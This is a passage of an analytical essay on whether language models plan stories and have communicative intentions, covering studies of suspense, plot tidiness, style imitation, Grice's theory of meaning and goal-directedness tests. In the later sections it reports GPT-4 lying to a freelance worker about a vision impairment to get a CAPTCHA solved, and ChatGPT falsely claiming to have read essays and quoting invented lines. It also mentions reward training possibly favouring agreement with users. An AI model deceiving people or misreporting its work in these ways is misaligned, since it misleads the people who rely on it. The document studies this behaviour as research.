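Guiding the model brought the course of suspense or humour 12% to 35% closer to the human originals, mostly without making the stories less coherent. In comedy, an unguided model tended to put a punchline in nearly every passage, while the guided one left room for set-ups, as human comedians do. Leaving that room is a small example of text preparing for a goal, since a set-up may get no laugh itself and serve only the joke that follows.

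The model that chose among the six versions also measured the final result, which favours the method. Li and colleagues did not ask people to compare complete stories from the competing systems, but they did check the model against groups of five readers, using pairs of continuations whose scores differed by more than 20 points. The model and the majority of readers chose the same continuation as the better match for the human original in 82.5% of cases for suspense and 72.2% for humour.

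The target also covers only the next passage, so the system follows the ups and downs of human stories but doesn't need a plan for the plot. For example, it could raise the suspense when the inspector looks at the clock without any plan for why the clock matters.

*Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool from Google DeepMind whose plans state what happens in each scene and what the audience learns and feels. The plans also contain goals for the narrator, such as revealing a character's flaw gradually, and require surprises to make sense in hindsight. For the nephew story, such a plan could specify that the audience learns about the stopped clock in the first scene but sees its importance only in the last. These are communicative goals because they concern what a reader should come to believe or feel. But writers can edit the plan at every level, so a person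 may have supplied the aim of the finished story.

### Tidy plots and hidden preparation

Russell and colleagues had a language model infer the premise of each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five models write stories from those premises. Another language model answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. A classifier using only the answers about narrative choices, not style, distinguished human stories from model stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100.

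| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

The model stories also had tighter chains of cause and effect and fewer loose ends than the human ones. A symbolic planner would produce stories like this, because it includes an event only if a later one depends on it. By that standard, the model stories look more organised, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models write one sentence after another without an aim.

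Human stories, however, had more revelations that change the meaning of earlier scenes, like the one about the stopped clock in the nephew story. The models seem better at leading a story to its ending than at hiding where it is going, which also fits the 100-Endings results. But the human stories had all been published in books, so editors had selected them, while the model stories had not been selected.

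Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (*Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, 2026) compared 60 human stories about sequences of film images with stories that five models wrote about the same images. They combined five measures of coherence into one score, including how long characters stay in the story and how varied the links between sentences are. According to Lappin (*LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, 2026), the human stories scored 0.50 and the models' averages ranged from 0.32 to 0.45. With a longer prompt that asked for more detail, the human score was 0.48 and the models' averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, though three of the five models scored slightly lower than before.

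The human stories were also harder to predict word by word. Their perplexity under Qwen3-VL, one of the models, was 13.58, compared with 3.12 to 4.31 for the model stories. Lappin concludes that human stories are both more cohesive and less predictable than model stories.

This is consistent with the finding that models write tidier plots, because the coherence score doesn't measure whether events cause one another. The gardener story could score well by keeping the same few characters throughout. The difference in perplexity is also weak evidence about plot. Models tend to write words to which they assign high probability, and other models with similar training will assign those words high probability too.

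### What models choose when they plan a story

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, tested what models prioritise before they write. They gave six models 200 possible requirements for a story, divided equally among style, events, characters and setting, and asked them to choose 20. The list was in random order and did not show the categories.

The models chose requirements about style 1.78 times as often as requirements about events. In a typical set of 20, about seven concerned style, five concerned setting, and four each concerned events and characters. The share for style did not change meaningfully when the instructions emphasised technical quality, including a cohesive plot, or when they emphasised creativity.

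The result fits the suspicion that models give more weight to style than to plot, but choosing requirements is different from writing a story. A story can meet many stylistic requirements at once, while a single requirement about its ending may be enough to organise the whole plot, so four requirements about events could be plenty. The test would be more informative if the models had then written the stories and readers had checked which requirements shaped them.

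### Passages in an author's style

Models can learn style well enough to impress expert readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American graduate programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors.

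Twenty-eight of the trained writers and 516 college-educated people compared pairs of passages without knowing which one a model had written. The writers never judged their own work. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons in which readers chose the model's passage, calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
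| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. It also removed many of the habits that make machine-written text recognizable. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. All three models are now old, so newer ones might do better from a prompt alone.

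This is strong evidence that a model can write a few hundred words of prose that experts prefer to a skilled writer's imitation of a famous author. The experts did not compare the model's prose with the famous authors' own writing, and Mirowski and colleagues note that writers find imitating a style a contrived task.

The models in the study also had very little to plan. Every prompt described in detail what happened in the original passage, so neither the models nor the human writers had to choose an ending or work out how to reach it. A model could win by describing the stopped clock as the author would, without any plan for the clock's role in the story.

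General readers preferred the writing of even the prompted models, so EQ-Bench's high scores for model stories are less likely to be a mistake by the judge. Some readers may have preferred it for the fluent prose that the rubric rewards. But better prose would probably not change how the stories are built. When Russell and colleagues had a model remove clichés and other stylistic faults from 278 Gemini stories, their classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9.

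### Longer fiction

Preparation matters most in a novel, where hundreds of pages may separate a clue from the event it prepares for, but it is also hardest to measure there. Sui and colleagues tested 100-Endings only on stories of up to 5,000 words. They expect it to stop working for novels, because almost every guess at the ending from the opening chapters would be wrong whether or not the author had a plan.

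Human ratings of long stories are also uncertain. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, readers compared three systems that each wrote long stories from the same five starting points. NarraWorld scored highest, with 84.5 out of 100 overall, four points more than the next system. But readers' scores for the same story differed by an average of 7.5 points on plot and 9 on style, so a four-point lead over five stories could easily disappear with other readers.

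In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared scripts for short drama episodes that professionals had adapted from novels with scripts that a model had adapted from the same novels. They preferred the human script in 47 of 75 judgements and the model's in 21, with 7 ties. When they preferred the human script, their most common complaint about the model's script was its dialogue. The novels had already supplied the plots, so the comparison tests the writing of individual scenes more than whether a model can keep an aim through a whole book.

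## Whether the model intends anything by its words

A language model can prepare a rhyme or change a reader's political opinion without necessarily meaning anything by its words. In 1957, Paul Grice defined what it takes for a speaker to mean something. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can satisfy this definition and, if it can't, whether its sentences are meaningless.

### What Grice requires of a speaker

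In Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends three things:

1. The utterance will have some effect on a hearer, such as a new belief.
2. The hearer will recognise that the speaker intends this effect.
3. This recognition will be part of the hearer's reason for responding as intended.

Suppose a host wants a guest to go home. If he yawns because he is tired and the guest leaves, he hasn't meant anything by the yawn. If he fakes a convincing yawn, he intends the guest to think he is tired, but this works only if the guest doesn't notice the intention, so he still hasn't meant anything in Grice's sense. If he instead gives a theatrical yawn, expecting the guest to see that he wants the visit to end and to leave for that reason, he has meant "It's time to go", just as if he had said it.

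This is a demanding standard because a speaker must want to affect someone's mind and have some idea of what that person will recognise. Cohen and Perrault's planner chose utterances for their effects on a hearer's beliefs, but did not require the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention.

Some aims behind a text also fall outside Grice's definition. A novelist who hides a clue in the description of a stopped clock wants readers to overlook its importance for now. Like the fake yawn, this works only if readers don't recognise the intention. A story can therefore serve an aim even if the author doesn't mean something, in Grice's sense, by every part of it.

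As Stone and Stojnić (2026) note in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Grice also hoped to explain what sentences mean in terms of what speakers mean. If he was right, a reason to doubt that a model has intentions is also a reason to doubt that its sentences mean anything.

### The sceptical arguments

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue roughly as follows:

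1. A language model learns only from linguistic form, the strings of characters or words in its training texts.
2. Meaning is the relation between a form and a communicative intent.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal that relation.
4. A system trained only on form therefore can't learn meaning.

They illustrate this with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words. The octopus could use "coconut" correctly in conversation but couldn't pick a coconut out of a group of objects, as Piantadosi and Hill (2022) recount in *Meaning without reference in large language models*.

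The argument covers only systems trained only to predict text. Most chatbots have also learned from human ratings, and many from images, so the sceptic needs a further argument for them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an argument with two premises. The first is that words have a literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, even though a baseball bat is stuck there. They conclude that her intention helped determine what "bat" meant.

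They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear or a car, and the speaker's intention helps determine which.

These intentions need not be conscious. Sita intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat". A child can meet this condition without knowing what a linguistic convention is.

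Their other premise is that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. They give several reasons:

- The program that divides text into tokens does so for efficiency, so many tokens are not units of meaning. It also gives "bat" the same number whichever meaning the writer had in mind.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for words.
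- Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one.
- A model chooses tokens partly at random and can give contradictory answers to the same question. A person may also choose among several wordings, but they would all express the same belief.

The argument about "bat" holds only for the model's input. As Stone and Stojnić explain, attention changes a word's representation to suit its context, and there is strong evidence that models distinguish between word senses internally. If a representation of the animal causes a model to write "bat", the model comes close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own condition for an unconscious intention. The rhyme experiments found that representations of planned words influence what a model writes in this way. A sceptic can reply that such a representation is about other words, not animals. The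 disagreement is then about what the model's internal states represent, which can't be settled by how text is divided into tokens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from chatbots but think readers supply the meaning. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly will take "bat" in the answer to mean the animal, because sports equipment would be irrelevant.

### Imitating writers who had aims

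People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they usually had a reason for writing it. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can predict a text better by inferring what its writer believes and wants. He claims that models sometimes form partial representations of these beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations shape the model's text as a person's intentions shape speech.

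To illustrate this, Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, including the contradictions. Each document listed ten statements by one author but didn't identify the author's type. A probe on the model's activations at the fifth token identified the type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote like that type 89% of the time.

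Andreas also discusses two experiments with real text. In 2017, researchers trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit's value made the model write positive or negative reviews.

The other experiment used questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the test questions, so the description of the writer affected how truthfully the model answered.

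These results are better evidence for the influence of a writer's attitude than for the pursuit of an aim. Favourable words run through most of a favourable review, so the unit may represent only the tone of the text. None of the experiments tested whether a model represents what a reader will recognise, which Grice requires.

Andreas doesn't conclude that the model itself has communicative intentions, since the encyclopedia model had no consistent beliefs from one document to the next and could imitate any of the authors. This reason probably applies less to chatbots, because developers train them to play one assistant fairly consistently.

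A model could write the nephew story by imitating a novelist who plans clues. To do this reliably, it would probably have to represent both the novelist's style and the plan. The plan would then organise the text, even if we attribute the intention to the imaginary novelist.

Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two kinds of intent. A sentence has semantic intent if it comes from an internal representation of its meaning. It has pragmatic intent if whoever produces it is trying to achieve something with it. Someone who mutters "The clock has stopped" in an empty room probably has semantic intent without pragmatic intent.

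They argue that models have semantic intent because a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Part of understanding "postage stamp" is knowing how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery, and models capture many such relations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same structure can have different interpretations. For example, the rules for "and" also describe an electrical switch that turns on only when both its inputs are on, and the switch doesn't mean anything.

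Piantadosi and Hill also thought models probably have some pragmatic intent, because models plan implicitly, though less well than people. The later rhyme experiments are evidence of such planning over short distances. But a plan to affect readers does not meet Grice's definition unless it includes their recognizing the intention to affect them.

A more cautious view is that models can form something like communicative intentions within a task a person has set. In a safety test OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to write out its reasoning, the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

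This case comes closer to Grice's definition than the movie-review unit does. The message was aimed at one person's belief, and such a lie normally works because the hearer recognises it as an attempt to explain something and trusts the speaker. But the evidence is a single anecdote about a model that outsiders couldn't examine. Any intention GPT-4 had also depended entirely on the task, whereas a lecturer's intention to explain one objection is part of a longer-term aim of teaching students. Models now work on much longer tasks, so they may keep such intentions for longer than GPT-4 could.

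### Meaning without communicative intentions

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's words can refer to things in the world, leaving aside whether the model itself refers to them. Suppose all Luke knows of the mathematician Peano comes from a sentence saying he proved arithmetic incomplete, and Luke repeats this in a text message. The claim is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but it is still about Peano. Luke's word refers to Peano because a history of use connects the name to him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, no such history would connect it to anyone.

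A model learns the name "Peano" from text that carries the name's history of use, so a lack of contact with the world doesn't by itself prevent the model's words from referring. This also weakens the octopus argument. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to beeches when they say "beech".

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require a minimal intention to use a word as one's community does. Children have this intention and ants don't, but the authors leave open whether language models do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such a general intention isn't always enough, because it wouldn't determine which of the two meanings of "bat" a speaker is using.

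Stone and Stojnić agree with the sceptics that chatbots lack communicative intentions, but they still think that chatbots produce meaningful sentences. They set out three claims that can't all be true:

- What chatbots write is meaningful.
- An utterance is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's output is meaningful, while Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement that meaning involve communicative intentions.

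They argue that we need meaning to explain what chatbots get wrong, because we can call a chatbot's claims false only if they mean something. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved, claimed to be reading "every word" and quoted lines she had not written.

In their account, a person utters the word that their brain's language system selects, and the word's meaning comes from its history and the conventions of the language. This also explains the bat example, where Sita's statement was false because her brain selected the word for the animal.

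Slips of the tongue are a better test, because the speaker says a word they did not intend. If somebody means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead, the statement is false rather than meaningless. This is good evidence that a word can keep its ordinary meaning even when the speaker did not intend to use it, but weaker evidence that words can have meaning without any intentions at all, since the speaker was still trying to tell somebody something in English.

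If Stone and Stojnić are right, a model's detective story can be about a nephew and a clock even if the model intends nothing. That would still leave open whether the model included the clock so that the reader could solve the murder.

They give three main reasons for denying that chatbots have communicative intentions:

- Training rewards text that human raters like, which need not express any particular claim. It could, for example, favour agreeing with whichever answer the user suggests.
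- Intending something involves committing to it and ruling out conflicting options. A system that picks the text with the highest expected reward may make no such commitment.
- The ratings reflect the preferences of paid workers, not the beliefs of the person now reading, and they don't track whether that reader recognises an intention.

These reasons rely heavily on how developers train chatbots. Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can't determine what a system means from its training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The same caution seems right for intentions. Some rewards also depend on the particular reader. In the political persuasion study, the reward model predicted how much the person in the conversation would change their mind, but even that reward didn't depend on whether the person recognised what the model was trying to do.

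### Measuring effort separately from skill

Researchers can test whether a model pursues a goal without first settling what its words mean. But a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has, and its success rate doesn't show which. Everitt and colleagues designed their measure, described earlier, to separate the two. They score a model by how much of the improvement over random choice that its abilities would allow it actually achieves.

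Suppose two models try to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. The first measures accurately enough to average 17 cm if it tries its best, while the second could average only 16.5 cm. If both average 16.2 cm, they perform equally well, but the second uses more of its ability. It scores 0.8 because it gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.5 cm, while the first scores 0.6 because it gained the same 1.2 cm out of a possible 2 cm.

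There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Take imprecise measurements of the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Use known heights to divide the blocks into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating heights and choosing the best arrangement |
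| Plan and execute | Plan the two towers and build them despite disruptions | The planning abilities above, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All of the above |

To estimate how well each model could do on the first task, the researchers asked it only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. In each of 10,000 simulations, they then added errors from this record to the blocks' true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

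They tested eight models in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the most goal-directed. Several models scored about 1 when they only had to choose an arrangement, but none clearly did so on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

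The goal-directedness scores depended on more than ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of each model.

The researchers also checked whether longer conversations made the models perform worse. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models organised the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the results. Poor organisation might explain them, although in the logs the models nearly always had the right general approach.

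Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measured abilities should have allowed.

A low score could come from a competing goal or habit as well as from a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. They did not measure whether the models pursued any goal other than the one in the prompt. The models they tested are also far behind current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how hard today's models try.

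A high score wouldn't be evidence of communicative intention either, since a chess program that always played as well as it could would score 1 without trying to communicate anything.

The method could still help researchers study goal-directed writing. They could test whether a model can identify a clue that would expose the nephew and predict whether readers will overlook it, then see whether the model uses these abilities when it writes the whole story. If it could choose good clues when asked but left them out of its stories, a lack of skill at choosing clues would not explain the failure.

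### Whether a borrowed goal can be the model's own

In most of these experiments, a person chose the model's goal. The best reason to deny that the goal is the model's own is that a different prompt could have made it pursue the opposite goal just as readily. A model that argues for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next doesn't seem to want anyone to believe either view. Its goal seems to belong to the user, just as the message in a bank's form letter belongs to the bank.

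The best reply is that people also pursue goals others give them. A barrister who defends whichever client comes next still intends the jury to believe each argument. On this view, intention depends on whether the goal guides the speaker's choice of words and whether the speaker keeps pursuing it after setbacks, not on where the goal came from.

The comparison with a form letter also fails when the user leaves most of the choices to the model. The bank decides what its letter will say, but a user who asks only for a detective story hasn't thought of the stopped clock that the model includes as a clue, so the user can't have intended it. If anyone intended the clue, the model did. A sceptic can still say that nobody intended it and that the model merely produced a pattern common in detective stories.

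A barrister also has reasons of their own for taking a case and can turn one down. A prompted model may have no further goal that explains why it follows its instructions. Reward training might supply one, because its effects remain after the prompt changes. A model trained to be helpful could adopt a user's goal in order to help. This tendency to help could be a goal of the model's even though it came from training, since people get many of their goals from their upbringing.

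However, reward training can leave a habit instead of the intended goal. For example, the program that bargained over hats and balls was trained to earn points, but it kept repeating its demands even when this made people walk away. To show that a trained goal is the model's own, researchers would need to find that the model changes its methods when circumstances change and keeps pursuing the goal when the prompt doesn't mention it.

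A test for communicative intention would also have to involve what the hearer recognises. For example, a model could play the host who wants a guest to leave, with some guests who take hints and others who miss them. If the model wrote "It's getting late" to guests who take hints and asked the others directly, its choice would depend on what each guest was likely to recognise. But a good imitator of polite hosts might do the same, so researchers would also need to find where the model represents what the guest will understand, and check that changing this representation changes the message.
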